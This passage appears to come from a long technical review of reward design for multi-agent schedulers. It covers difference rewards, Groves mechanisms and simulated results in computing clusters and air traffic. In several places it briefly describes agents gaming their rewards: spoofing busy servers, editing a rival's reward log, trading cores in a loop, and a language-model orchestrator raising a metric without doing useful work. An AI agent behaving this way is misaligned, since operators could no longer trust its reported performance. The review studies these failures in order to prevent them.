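| Accidental steering | Agents' combined actions push the system into a state that at least one of them didn't anticipate | Ten agents each start one more job, and together they exhaust the memory |
| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals get in each other's way | Two teams spend their budgets bidding against each other for machines |
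| Adversarial optimisation | One agent exploits gaps in another's model | An agent times its jobs to arrive just after a rival has committed to a server |
| Input spoofing and filtering | One agent feeds another false or selected evidence | An agent queues jobs it will cancel, so that a server looks busy |
| Goal co-option | One agent changes another's reward, data or output | An agent edits the log used to calculate a rival's reward |

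Very simple programs can cause accidental steering. Manheim cites two pricing bots on Amazon whose interaction drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars.

In Manheim's model of coordination failure, agents bid for shares of a resource and use the rest of their money to exploit it. Suppose two teams have 10 credits each. If both bid 1, each gets half of the machines and has 9 credits left to run jobs. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Manheim argues that this waste can occur even when the agents' goals are identical, if they don't coordinate.

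Manheim concludes that such failures are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems, because every model is a simplification and uncoordinated agents can't fully represent one another. Like Wang and Huang's theorem, this conclusion is little help in estimating how much harm to expect. Manheim offers simplified models and examples, and describes the failures seen by the time of the paper as minimally disruptive.

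Manheim also traces all five modes to models that don't fully account for other agents. That explanation doesn't cover the ten jobs. Better prediction could stop their agents from exhausting the memory by accident, but all ten would still choose server A over B even with perfect models of one another.

### When the distinction changes the remedy

If one owner writes all the rewards, the owner can change them so that each agent's reward accounts for the delay it causes other agents. This doesn't work when the agents serve different users, because an agent that sacrifices its own user's job is no longer doing what that user wants. The operator has to change the rules instead.

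One rule change is to slow a resource down on purpose. If server A took 11 minutes per job whenever it held more than five jobs, no agent would move a sixth job there. Each server would end up with five jobs, and the slowdown would never take effect. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* shows that raising delays on two parallel links can cut the worst-case ratio from 4/3 to about 1.19, and that no such scheme does better.

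Sometimes an operator doesn't need to change the rewards or the rules. In the example with three jobs and six servers, the operator could assign the good plan, and selfish agents would keep to it. This approach would fail in the example with ten jobs, because the first agent to reconsider would leave server B.

Hostile agents call for other measures. Manheim considers limiting how hard an agent optimises, for example by having it choose at random among good options rather than always take the best. Such limits can prevent accidental harm, but Manheim notes that they do not protect an agent from others that exploit it. If an agent can edit a rival's reward log, the problem is access rights, and changing the rival's reward will not solve it.

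Other remedies improve how agents treat one another but don't fix a bad objective. Kwon and colleagues study reward sharing, in which each agent's reward becomes a weighted mix of everyone's, which can make selfish agents take account of one another. But if all the agents already have the same reward and the weights add up to one, the mix equals the original reward, so any flaws in it remain.

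## The test that a higher agent reward must mean a better system

When one owner controls all the agents, the owner can replace their selfish rewards with better ones. A good replacement must reward choices that help the whole system and be something an agent can learn from. The theory Wolpert and Tumer began in 1999 is largely about meeting both requirements together, because the obvious ways to meet one tend to sacrifice the other.

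### Factored rewards

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, give a compact definition of a reward that agrees with the system objective. Let z stand for the choices of all the agents, and let z′ be the same except that one agent has chosen differently. That agent's reward g is factored if, for every such pair,

g(z) ≥ g(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′)

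The selfish reward in the ten-job example fails this test, because the sixth job to choose server A raises its own reward by 4 and lowers G by 1.

The definition changes one agent's choice at a time. A weaker test would require only that any change which raises every agent's reward also raises G. Selfish rewards in the ten-job example pass that test because they add up to G, yet the jobs still crowd onto server A. The weaker test is not enough because agents don't look for changes that would benefit everyone. Wolpert and Tumer make the same point about rush-hour traffic. Everyone might arrive sooner if all drivers behaved as though there were metering lights on the ramps, but each driver would gain by not doing so.

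### Why a team reward is hard to learn from

The simplest factored reward is G itself, given to every agent. This team reward can't rise when G falls, because they are the same number. But each agent's effect on it gets harder to detect as the number of agents grows.

Suppose an owner runs a hundred copies of the two-server cluster, each with its own ten jobs, and G is minus the total time over all of them. In one copy, four jobs stay on A, five stay on B, and the agent for the last job tries both servers. Choosing A over B would improve G by one minute. But the 990 jobs in the other copies pick servers at random on every trial, so the total varies with a standard deviation of about 33 minutes. The agent would need roughly 9,000 trials of each server before a one-minute difference was twice its standard error. With a thousand copies, it would need about 90,000.

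Wolpert and Tumer measure this problem with a ratio called *learnability*:

learnability = (average change in g when the agent alone changes its choice) / (average change in g when the other agents change theirs)

Both averages ignore the direction of the change. For the team reward in this example, the ratio is roughly 1/30. Multiplying a reward by ten leaves its learnability the same, because both averages grow tenfold. The ratio can help a designer choose between rewards, but it cannot by itself predict how well an agent will do, which also depends on the learning method and the number of possible actions.

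The selfish reward is easy to learn from here because a job's own time does not depend on the other 99 copies. In *Collectives for Multiple Resource Job Scheduling Across Heterogeneous Servers*, Tumer and Lawson compare the team reward to paying employees in stock options. Stock options align employees with the company, but they usually work better in small companies, because an employee of a large one can hardly see any effect of their own work on the share price.

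In general, no reward can both pass this test and be perfectly learnable. A perfectly learnable reward would depend only on the agent's own choice. In the ten-job example, server A is the better choice for G when at most four other jobs are on it, and B is better otherwise. A reward that ignored the other jobs would always favour the same server, even when that server was the worse choice for G.

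Wolpert and colleagues showed both failures in a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which 168 simulated agents each pick one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with x visitors is worth x·e^(−x/6), which is highest at six visitors. The best plan therefore puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. Under the selfish reward, each agent receives an equal share of its night's value. An agent on the crowded night gets almost nothing but would get 0.31 by moving to a good night, which would lower that night's value from 2.21 to 2.18. Enough agents moved for this reason to spoil every night. Agents with the team reward reached the best plan, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as agents with the kind of reward described next.

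### Subtracting what the agent cannot change

A *difference reward* starts from G and subtracts a term that does not depend on the agent's own choice:

g(z) = G(z) − D(choices of the other agents)

If the agent alone changes its choice, the other agents' choices stay the same, and so does D. Therefore

g(z′) − g(z) = [G(z′) − D] − [G(z) − D] = G(z′) − G(z)

The agent's reward rises exactly when G rises, and by the same amount, so every difference reward is factored. A good choice of D also makes the reward easier to learn from. In the hundred-copy example, D can include the total time of the other 99 copies, which cancels out and leaves the one-minute effect visible. As *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* explains, the subtraction shrinks the denominator of the learnability ratio and leaves the numerator unchanged.

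The best-known version is the *wonderful life utility*, in which D is the value G would have without the agent. Wolpert and Tumer named it after the Frank Capra film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

This reward fixes the problem in the ten-job example. If server A has n jobs, they take n² minutes in total, and with one fewer job they would take (n − 1)² minutes. The n-th job therefore adds n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1 minutes to the system's total. Of these, n are its own time and n − 1 are the delay it causes the other jobs. A job on B always adds 10 minutes.

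| Jobs on A, counting this one | Cost to the system of choosing A | Cost to the system of choosing B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 10 | A |
| 5 | 9 | 10 | A |
| 6 | 11 | 10 | B |
| 7 | 13 | 10 | B |

An agent gains by choosing A if its job is the fifth there, but not if it is the sixth. If A already has more than five jobs, any agent there gains by leaving. The only equilibrium is five jobs on each server, which gives the best possible total of 75 minutes.

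One agent's gain can still lower the rewards of others. When the fifth job moves to A, its reward rises from −10 to −9 and the total time falls from 76 minutes to 75. But the rewards of the four jobs already on A fall from −7 to −9, so the sum of all ten rewards falls from −88 to −95. An operator who tracked that sum would conclude that the system had got worse. These rewards, unlike the selfish ones, don't add up to G, so the operator has to monitor G separately.

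Difference rewards are not the only factored ones. Wolpert and Tumer prove that a reward is factored exactly when it has the form

g = Φ(choices of the other agents, G)

where Φ rises whenever G rises. The main step of the proof is short. With the other agents fixed, if two of an agent's choices lead to the same G, a factored reward must give them the same g. The agent's own choice can therefore affect its reward only through G. A difference reward is the case in which Φ simply subtracts D.

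### Choosing what to subtract

Removing an agent is one form of *clamping*, which means replacing the agent's choice with a fixed one and recalculating G. The fixed choice can also be an ordinary action, such as always using server B. Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that the resulting reward is factored whichever fixed choice the designer uses.

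Another reward, called the *aristocrat utility*, is G minus its average value over the agent's possible choices, weighted by how likely the agent is to make each one. It is positive when the agent's choice was better than its average one and negative when it was worse. The table compares these rewards for one job in the ten-job example, assuming for the aristocrat utility that the agent picks each server half the time.

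| Reward | Chooses A, four others there | Chooses B, four others on A | Chooses A, five others there | Chooses B, five others on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −5 | −10 | −6 | −10 |
| Team | −75 | −76 | −76 | −75 |
| Wonderful life, job removed | −9 | −10 | −11 | −10 |
| Wonderful life, job clamped to B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Aristocrat | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Under every reward except the selfish one, the agent's reward is one minute better on A when four of the other nine jobs are there, and one minute better on B when five are on A. These rewards differ in how much noise the other jobs add. If those jobs pick servers at random, the team reward has a variance of 11.25. Averaged over the agent's two choices, the variance is 4.5 for either wonderful life reward and 2.25 for the aristocrat reward.

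Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* shows that, under fairly mild approximations, the aristocrat utility is the easiest difference reward to learn from. But calculating it is circular, because the average requires the probabilities of the agent's choices, and those probabilities will change once the agent starts training on the new reward.

As a workaround, they clamp the agent to its average action, even if no agent could take that action. In the ten-job example, that would put half a job on each server. The total time then differs from the true average by a constant quarter of a minute, so the approximation doesn't affect the agent's choice. With other objectives, the error could vary with what the other agents do, which could add noise but still wouldn't make the agent favour the wrong choice.

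### The same subtraction in auctions

Economists reached a similar formula while working on a different problem. The operator of a shared server doesn't know how much each user values it, and if the operator simply asks, users have a reason to exaggerate. Parkes (2004), in *On Learnable Mechanism Design*, describes a family of solutions called Groves mechanisms. The operator chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each user then receives a payment equal to the reported value for everyone else, minus an amount that depends only on the other users' reports. The user ends up with

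own value + reported value for everyone else − a term the user cannot affect

This has the form of a difference reward, with total value as G. If the user reports honestly, the operator chooses the allocation that maximises the first two terms, so honesty is the user's best strategy whatever the others report.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves version subtracts the highest total value the other users could have had without this one. Suppose three users value a single slot on a server at 9, 6 and 2 credits. The first user gets the slot, which would otherwise have gone to the second for a value of 6. The winner therefore gains 9 − 6 = 3 credits, the same as if they had paid 6 for the slot. For a single item, this is the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In the repaired ten-job example, the corresponding charge is the n − 1 minutes of delay that a job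 on A causes the others.

Tumer and Lawson regard the wonderful life utility as a generalisation of these ideas. An engineer who builds the agents can clamp them to any action, even an impossible one, and this freedom can be useful. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari's *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes a simulation in which agents chose formats for their music collections. Clamping an agent to having every format worked much better than clamping it to having no format, which is close to a Groves mechanism.

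Traditional mechanism design also rarely addresses learning, because it assumes that participants already play their equilibrium strategies. Parkes therefore proposes a hybrid of Groves payments and the wonderful life utility for users whose software learns by trial and error. This is possible because a payment can change a user's incentives without changing what the user wants from the server.

### What the agent would have to know

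In the ten-job example, an agent can calculate its wonderful life reward from the number of jobs on its own server. Similarly, in the bar problem an agent needs only the attendance on the night it chose, while the team reward requires the attendance on all seven nights.

Rewards are harder to calculate on a real cluster because the effects of a choice spread over time. If one job starts early, every job behind it may start late, and other agents may respond by sending their jobs elsewhere. A simulator could replay the schedule without the job, but calculating rewards for 1,000 agents would take 1,000 replays each time.

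Under Wolpert and Tumer's theory, the designer can avoid replays by taking a record of what happened, clamping parts of it, and calculating G from the altered record, even if no real system could have produced it. To guarantee a factored reward, the designer has to clamp everything the agent's choice could have affected, which Wolpert and Tumer call the agent's *effect set*.

A designer can easily get this wrong. Suppose the record for the ten-job example lists the time each job took, and the designer deletes only the agent's own entry. The other jobs' recorded times still include the delay the agent caused, so the subtracted term depends on the agent's choice. The difference in G is then minus the agent's own time, which is the selfish reward again.

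The guarantee holds again if the agent's reward includes the times of all the jobs it could have delayed, as well as its own. But those times add more noise from other agents' choices. In a busy cluster where one job can delay nearly all the others, this reward is almost the same as the team reward.

The estimate of the subtracted term D doesn't have to be accurate, because any D that depends only on the other agents is acceptable. An error that depends only on them leaves the reward factored, though D then cancels less noise. Errors that vary with the agent's own choice are harmful. For example, if a simulator underestimates how much large jobs delay others, an agent can gain by running large jobs in ways that lower G.

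The approach also assumes that the designer can calculate G for a situation that never happened. This is straightforward when G is total response time. If G comes from a user survey, the designer would need a model of how users would have answered without one particular job.

### Where aligned agents get stuck

A factored reward guarantees that when every agent has made its best choice given the others' choices, no agent can improve G by changing only its own choice. The system could still be far from its best state, because reaching that state may require several agents to change their choices at once.

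Suppose two identical machines must run four jobs that need 2, 2, 1 and 1 hours, and G is minus the makespan. Both two-hour jobs are on one machine and both one-hour jobs are on the other, so the last job finishes at hour 4. Moving a one-hour job would raise the makespan to 5 hours. Moving a two-hour job would leave it at 4, because the other machine would then have 2 + 1 + 1 hours of work. No agent can improve G alone, but swapping a two-hour job with a one-hour job would cut the makespan to 3 hours.

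Agents that occasionally try neutral moves can still escape this state by luck. If a two-hour job moved despite gaining nothing, a one-hour job could then move the other way and reduce the makespan to 3.

The bad plan in the earlier example with three jobs and six servers is harder to leave. If one job alone switches to the two servers it uses in the good plan, the total rises from 15 minutes to 16, so a factored reward gives every agent a reason to keep its current servers, just as the selfish reward does.

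Factored rewards guarantee that the best plan is an equilibrium, since no agent can improve on the highest possible G. They therefore reduce the price of stability to 1, but not necessarily the price of anarchy. Wolpert and colleagues (1999) conclude that a factored system can't suffer a tragedy of the commons, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. This is true of harm that one agent could undo alone, as in the ten-job example, but not of every collective failure.

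Agents can also overshoot when they learn at the same time. With four jobs on A, each of the six agents on B would improve G by moving to A alone. If all six move together, every job ends up on A and the total rises from 76 minutes to 100. In their experiments, Tumer and Wolpert had the agents start learning a few at a time, to reduce the effect of so many changing their behaviour at once.

Designers sometimes replace G with a smoother objective to make learning easier for the agents. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari did this for bin packing, where items must fit into as few containers as possible. They trained the agents on a score that favours containers that are either full or empty, then judged the results by the number of containers used. The smoother objective is another proxy, so a reward that is factored for it may not be factored for G.

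### Aligned with what?

The theory takes G as given, so if G is a bad objective, agents with factored rewards will pursue it more effectively. In the small cluster, for example, correcting the long-job agent's reward would improve mean slowdown but make the storm forecast late.

The criterion is closely related to Skalse and colleagues' theorem on unhackable rewards, under which a useful proxy generally has to rank policies in the same order as the true reward. A factored reward ranks one agent's choices in the same order as G when the other agents' choices are fixed. This guarantee is narrower because it covers only one agent's changes and treats G as the true reward.

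A reward can also meet one condition and fail the other when results are uncertain. Suppose a reliable server always gives a G of 5, while an unreliable one gives 0 or 6 with equal probability. A reward that converts G values of 0, 5 and 6 into 0, 1 and 10 is factored, because it rises whenever G does. But the unreliable server averages 5 on this reward and the reliable one only 1, so an agent that maximises its average reward will choose the unreliable server and lower the average G from 5 to 3.

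Wolpert and Tumer's definition does not rule this out, because their framework treats the world as deterministic and counts chance events as part of the fixed surroundings. Difference rewards avoid the problem because they subtract from G a term that the agent can't affect. This doesn't change the difference in average result between any two choices, so an agent that maximises its average reward also maximises the average G, given how the others behave.

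### Measuring partial alignment

Rewards in working systems are often only partly factored. Klinkhammer, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Learning in Complex Domains*, define a score that measures how factored a reward is. For a given situation, they compare each possible action with every other. The score is the share of comparisons in which the agent's reward and the global reward change in the same direction. If there are too many actions or situations to check them all, a sample gives an estimate.

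In the ten-job example, the selfish reward's score depends heavily on which situations are in the sample. An agent can face zero to nine other jobs on A. A is better for G with up to four others there, and B is better with five or more. The selfish reward is higher on A with up to eight others and equal on A and B with nine. Both measures rank the choices the same way in five of the ten situations, so the score is 50% if each situation counts equally. But selfish agents end up with eight or nine others on A, where the score is zero. A designer who sampled only random choices from the start of training would miss the zero score.

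These figures leave out comparisons of an action with itself. The published formula includes them and counts them as disagreements, so with two actions even a perfectly aligned reward can't score above 50%. It also counts ties as disagreements, so even the team reward loses points in the four-job example, where moving a two-hour job leaves the makespan unchanged. The score is therefore more useful for comparing rewards on the same situations than as an absolute measure.

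Klinkhammer and colleagues use this test to compare rewards. They train simulated exploration robots separately on simple rewards, such as approaching a point of interest or joining other robots. During a task, each robot looks up the most similar situation in a stored sample and follows the behaviour whose reward was best aligned with the system reward, G, in that situation. A scheduler could use the same method to choose between a policy trained for short response times and one trained for tight packing, if its designers could calculate G for the sampled situations.

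A high score can also hide serious disagreements, because the score depends on how often the rewards disagree, not how much G falls when they do. In the ten-job example, the system loses 1 minute if the sixth job moves selfishly to A and 7 minutes if the ninth does, but each move counts as one disagreement. A designer could record the average loss in G alongside the score.

If 1,000 random comparisons show no disagreement between the agent's reward and system performance, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that makes thousands of decisions a day would regularly encounter such cases, and training would reinforce any choice that raised its reward in them.

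## Experiments with system-aligned rewards in scheduling

If the theory is right, agents with difference rewards should schedule better than agents with selfish or team rewards. Researchers have tested this on computing jobs and air traffic. Others have tried markets, or hints from queueing theory, to make many schedulers serve one system. All the tests described here ran in simulators.

### Two hundred agents on fifty servers

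Tumer and Lawson simulated a network of 50 servers, most with two to four neighbours. Each server has a processing speed and an amount of a second resource, such as memory, both whole numbers from 1 to M. Each job needs a number of processing cycles and an amount of memory, both in the same range. A slow server can still finish a long job, but a server with too little memory for a job can't run it. At each time step, every server receives a new job with probability r.

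A server runs one job at a time and considers only the first job in its queue. If that job needs more memory than the server has, the server sits idle until the job is forwarded. New jobs join the back of the queue, but forwarded jobs go to the front, so that the network has to handle difficult jobs instead of forwarding them indefinitely. If all sizes are equally likely, a random job doesn't fit on a random server 25% of the time when M is 2, and 44% of the time when M is 8.

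Each server has four agents, one for each combination of low or high processing and memory needs. When a job reaches the front of the queue, the agent for its type keeps it or sends it to a neighbour. The agent learns a probability for each option rather than a single best destination, because sending every job to the same neighbour might overload it.

The probabilities stay fixed for a run of 400 time steps, after which the program calculates the rewards and clears the queues. For the first 100 runs, every agent uses random probabilities and records the rewards. From then on, each agent generates new settings close to its current one and estimates their rewards from its records, giving more weight to recent runs and similar settings. It then picks one at random, favouring those with high estimates.

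The system objective G is the share of jobs entering during a run that the network completes, weighted by importance. Team agents receive G as their reward, while selfish agents receive the completed share of the jobs they handled themselves. A third group receives a "wonderful life" difference reward.

Tumer and Lawson compared these agents with random forwarding and with load balancing. Under load balancing, a server whose load is above the network average sends its most demanding job towards the least-loaded server. This requires information about the whole network, which the agents don't have.

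### The scores in four settings

The scores below are the values of G after 400 runs, averaged over 50 random networks.

| Control | Few arrivals, similar machines (r = 0.2, M = 2) | Few arrivals, varied machines (r = 0.2, M = 8) | Many arrivals, similar machines (r = 0.8, M = 2) | Many arrivals, varied machines (r = 0.8, M = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.932 | 0.644 | 0.626 | 0.194 |
| Selfish reward | 0.932 | 0.635 | 0.614 | 0.202 |
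| Team reward | 0.947 | 0.670 | 0.638 | 0.198 |
| Difference reward | 0.979 | 0.793 | 0.691 | 0.249 |
| Load balancing | 0.997 | 0.225 | 0.645 | 0.097 |
| Estimated best possible | 1 | 1 | 0.781 | 0.395 |

(The random score in the third setting is calculated from the published percentage gains.)

The difference reward beat the other two rewards in every setting. With few arrivals and varied machines, it closed 42% of the gap between random forwarding and the estimated best, while the team reward closed 7.5%. Selfish agents scored below random forwarding in three of the four settings, though only by 0.0001 in the first. In the hardest setting, they did slightly better than both random forwarding and the team reward. The published scores have no error margins, so gaps this small may be noise.

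Load balancing performed best in the easiest setting but lost to random forwarding in both settings with varied machines. Tumer and Lawson explain that load balancing tries to even out the whole queue and does nothing about an unsuitable job blocking the front. Random forwarding sometimes moves that job. Balance was a bad proxy for finishing jobs in those settings. However, this load balancer, as described, doesn't check whether the destination has enough memory for the job. A version that did might score much higher, so the result is weak evidence that learning beats good load balancing.

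The paper's summary is also more favourable than its tables. According to the summary, agents with the difference reward outperform load balancing by up to four times, but the largest ratio in the tables is 0.793/0.225, or about 3.5. Team agents did worse than load balancing in both settings with similar machines and completed two or three times as many jobs in the other two, though the summary describes them as only marginally better.

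G also has a weakness when every job has the same weight, because a network with more work than it can finish then scores best by completing the easy jobs and abandoning the demanding ones. In the hardest setting, even the estimated best result leaves 60% of the jobs unfinished, and the scores don't show which ones.

### Was the difference reward really factored?

Tumer and Lawson calculate the subtracted term, which must not depend on the agent's own choice, by deleting from the record every job the agent handled, whether it kept the job or passed it on. They don't rerun the network without the agent. By their description, this leaves

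reward = weight of the completed jobs the agent handled / weight of all jobs that entered

They regard this reward as factored. The following analysis of the formula, which is not theirs, suggests that it is only partly so.

Suppose ten equally important jobs enter during a run, and one agent handles only one of them. If the agent keeps the job, its slow server doesn't finish it in time, while a neighbouring server completes two other jobs and the rest of the network completes six. If the agent forwards the job, the job goes to the front of the neighbour's queue and uses up the time that the other two needed.

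| Quantity | Agent keeps the job | Agent forwards the job |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Subtracted term, from deleting the agent's job | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reward as calculated | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reward from a rerun in which the agent always keeps the job | 0 | −0.1 |

Forwarding lowers G but raises the reward, because the harm to the other two jobs appears in both G and the subtracted term and so cancels out. This is the same mistake as deleting only the agent's own entry in the ten-job example.

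The agent also influences which jobs it handles. If it keeps a job that can't run, the queue stays blocked and later jobs never reach the agent. Clearing the blockage brings in more jobs, some of which the network will complete, so here the reward usually encourages behaviour that helps the system.

That may explain much of the difference reward's advantage over the selfish reward. The two formulas differ only in their denominators. The difference reward divides by the weight of all the jobs that entered, which depends on arrivals and not on the agents, so it amounts to counting the agent's completed jobs. The selfish reward is a success rate. If an agent clears a blocked queue and goes from completing 9 of 10 jobs to 15 of 20, its count rises but its success rate falls from 90% to 75%.

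One simple reward therefore worked well in this network, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from alignment with G and how much from using a count instead of a rate. Rerunning the simulation with each agent clamped in turn would be a cleaner test, but it would need 200 extra runs for every set of rewards.

### Recalculating the result for air traffic

Air traffic control is another scheduling problem in which one decision delays others further along. Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, placed agents at "fixes", the map points that make up flight plans. Each agent sets the distance that aircraft must keep between them as they approach its fix. A larger distance relieves congestion downstream but causes delays upstream. The objective combines the two:

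G = −[(1 − α) × delay + α × congestion]

where α sets their relative importance. The congestion penalty grows exponentially as the number of aircraft in a sector, a block of airspace, rises above its official capacity.

The agents were tested in FACET, a NASA simulator used by the US Federal Aviation Administration and the aviation industry. To calculate an agent's difference reward exactly, FACET must recalculate the aircraft counts with that agent's setting clamped, which takes seconds per agent. Converting the counts into penalties takes only microseconds.

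To save time, Tumer and Agogino also estimated each agent's effect on the counts from earlier runs, assuming that agents act independently and that only one agent typically affects each aircraft. Suppose a sector averages 14 aircraft when the agent uses a short distance and 11 when it uses the fixed setting. If the count is 16 today with the short distance, the estimate for the fixed setting is 16 − 14 + 11 = 13. The program can then calculate the penalties for 13 aircraft without another simulation.

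This method includes the agent's effect on the whole sector, which deleting jobs from a record does not. It is less reliable if an aircraft passes several agents, because a delay at one fix changes when the aircraft reaches the next. The error may then depend on the agent's own choice, which is the harmful kind of error.

In the best cases, agents with these personalised rewards reduced congestion by 45% compared with agents that all received G, and by 67% compared with Monte Carlo estimation, an industry method that simulates various changes and selects the best. The congestion figures alone don't show how delays changed.

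In *Adaptive Management of Air Traffic Flow*, Tumer and Agogino also let agents hold departures on the ground and reroute aircraft, and reported up to 80% less congestion than with a global reward. In *Evolving Distributed Agents for Managing Air Traffic*, Agogino and Tumer replaced reinforcement learning with an evolutionary method in a larger scenario, with 300 aircraft and two points of congestion. Dividing control among agents that all used the system's score improved results by 40% over a direct evolutionary search, and difference evaluations added another 30%. This comparison separates the benefit of having many agents from the benefit of giving them better rewards.

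Agogino's *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* describes a later project that optimised the entire US airspace at once, with 5,910 aircraft. It used a faster simulator and a neural network to estimate rewards. In *Addressing Hard Constraints in the Air Traffic Problem*, Curran, Agogino and Tumer extended the approach from penalties to limits that a traffic plan must not break.

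The objective, G, is still a proxy. Tumer and Agogino left fairness between airlines out of G, so agents could improve G by repeatedly delaying the same airline. G also counts only aircraft inside the observed sectors. An aircraft held outside them until the simulation ends adds nothing to either penalty, much as a job that never finishes adds nothing to an average over finished jobs. Whether agents could exploit this depends on how long the simulation runs.

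### Selfish agents that trade processor cores

Difference rewards suit a system whose owner controls every agent. For agents that pursue their own interests, Kölle, Rietdorf and Schmid kept the selfish rewards and added a market (*Decentralized scheduling through an adaptive, trading-based multi-agent system*, 2022). An agent earns a job's priority value when the job finishes. If it needs a core that another agent is using, it can offer that agent part of its reward in exchange for access. A fixed program, the auctioneer, gives idle cores to the highest bidder.

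The first test mixed common, long, low-priority jobs with rare, short, high-priority ones. Trading significantly reduced the slowdown of high-priority jobs compared with the auctioneer alone, because agents running long jobs learned to sell their cores. This is what the market was meant to do, but an improvement for one type of job doesn't prove that the system did better overall.

An agent whose offer succeeds also earns the job's priority value immediately, while the seller receives its reward only when a job finishes. This delay is a useful safeguard because, if both were rewarded immediately, two agents could collect rewards by trading a core back and forth without finishing any jobs, like the CoastRunners boat circling its targets.

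In further tests, the agents set their own prices, and Kölle and colleagues compared two rewards for the price-setting part of each agent. The "commercial" reward is the job's priority minus the price, or 0.5 if they are equal. The "non-commercial" reward is the full priority, as long as the price doesn't exceed the priority. Six jobs, each with a priority of 5, competed for two or four cores.

| Reward for setting prices | Price with two cores | Price with four cores |
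|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Rises to the maximum of 5 | Settles significantly lower |
| Non-commercial | Rises to the maximum of 5 | Rises to the maximum of 5 |

Under the non-commercial reward, a higher bid improves an agent's chance of getting a core without reducing its reward. Prices therefore stop indicating whether cores are scarce, and would mislead an operator who used them to decide when to buy more machines. But in a test with three levels of priority, this reward produced faster results for the most important jobs. Which reward is better depends on whether the operator wants prices to rank jobs or to measure scarcity.

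The largest test had only four agents and four cores, but a single network making all of one agent's decisions would still have had to choose among about 3.6 million combinations of offers and responses (125 × 28,561). The published table gives about ten times as many, apparently a misprint. Kölle and colleagues avoided such a large choice by splitting each agent into smaller networks, one for each core and each waiting job.

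### Guiding a larger cluster towards balance

Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, tackle the noise in team rewards differently. Their method, DG-PG, keeps the team reward but adds guidance from a simple model of how the cluster ought to look. For each agent,

learning signal = (1 − α) × signal from the team reward − α × guidance

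guidance = job size × (load on the chosen server − reference load for that server)

where α, which is unrelated to the α in the air traffic objective, is the weight on the guidance. The reference load gives each server work in proportion to its capacity. The actual formula adds up the guidance for processors and memory.

Suppose two servers with capacities of 30 and 10 each carry 10 units of work. Their reference loads are 15 and 5. For a job of size 2, the guidance is 2 × (10 − 15) = −10 on the large server and 2 × (10 − 5) = 10 on the small one. Because the formula subtracts the guidance, the agent learns to favour the large server.

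Yang and Liu tested DG-PG on simulated servers based on Amazon's machine types, with varied jobs and changing arrival rates. Each agent places one arriving job, and the team reward penalises long queues and energy use. With five servers, DG-PG reached a mean training reward of −14.2. MAPPO and IPPO, two standard methods that lack DG-PG's guidance, reached −34.1 and −39.8 even with 2.5 times as much training.

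Against a conventional rule called Best-Fit, the gains mostly disappeared. Best-Fit puts each job on the fullest server that still has room for it. These are mean scores on 40 test scenarios, where higher is better:

| Servers | DG-PG | Best-Fit | Random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −44.9 | −46.3 | −84.2 |
| 10 | −43.5 | −43.7 | −78.7 |
| 20 | −40.5 | −41.9 | −80.0 |
| 50 | −41.7 | −41.1 | −66.8 |
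| 100 | −41.5 | −40.7 | −60.5 |
| 200 | −46.4 | −41.0 | −60.0 |

DG-PG was slightly ahead of Best-Fit with up to 20 servers and behind with 50 or more. DG-PG's scores come from the best saved copy of the trained agents. In the current version of the paper, Yang and Liu choose that copy by its score on the test scenarios themselves, which favours lucky results and gives DG-PG an advantage that Best-Fit does not get.

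The current version covers up to 1,500 servers. At that size, training came within 10% of its final reward after about six rounds. This measures how soon learning levels off, so agents that quickly settled on a mediocre policy would also score well.

Yang and Liu prove, under several assumptions, that the guidance doesn't change where training can settle. The most important assumption is that moving towards the reference load always improves the system objective. For scheduling, they prove that such a move makes the load more balanced, but they assume that better balance means better performance, which can be false even for their own reward.

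Suppose two servers each have a capacity of 10, with energy-efficiency ratings of 1.08 and 0.70, and there are 8 units of work and no queues. Under the published formula, the energy penalty is 8/1.08 = 7.4 if the more efficient server takes all the work, and 4/1.08 + 4/0.70 = 9.4 if the work is split equally. In this case, guiding the agents towards balance leads them to a worse result. Best-Fit packs work together instead of spreading it, and its strong scores also suggest that balance is a doubtful goal for this cluster.

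Yang and Liu acknowledge that the assumptions may not hold exactly, in which case the guidance can change which policies are best. In the earlier tests, they therefore reduced its weight from 0.9 to 0.2 during training. In their theory, however, guidance should increase with the number of agents, and in the current version the weight stays at 0.9 for clusters of 100 or more servers. The largest systems therefore rely most heavily on the proxy instead of the reward it is meant to serve.

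A difference reward would avoid that conflict because it stays aligned with the objective at any weight. Yang and Liu object that it requires an exact simulator, which is often impractical for large systems. Their own experiments ran in a simulator, so they could have compared their method with difference rewards at the smaller sizes, but they did not.

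## Language models that schedule other agents

Unlike the schedulers covered so far, a language model that manages other agents defines the jobs as well as assigning them, which gives it more ways to raise a metric without getting more useful work done.

### How an orchestrator divides a task

An orchestrator is a language model that splits a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines their results into a final answer. *SwarmBench* (2026) describes an orchestrator that creates these subagents while it works, giving each one a role, an underlying model, tools and instructions for its part of the task. The subagents can run in parallel.

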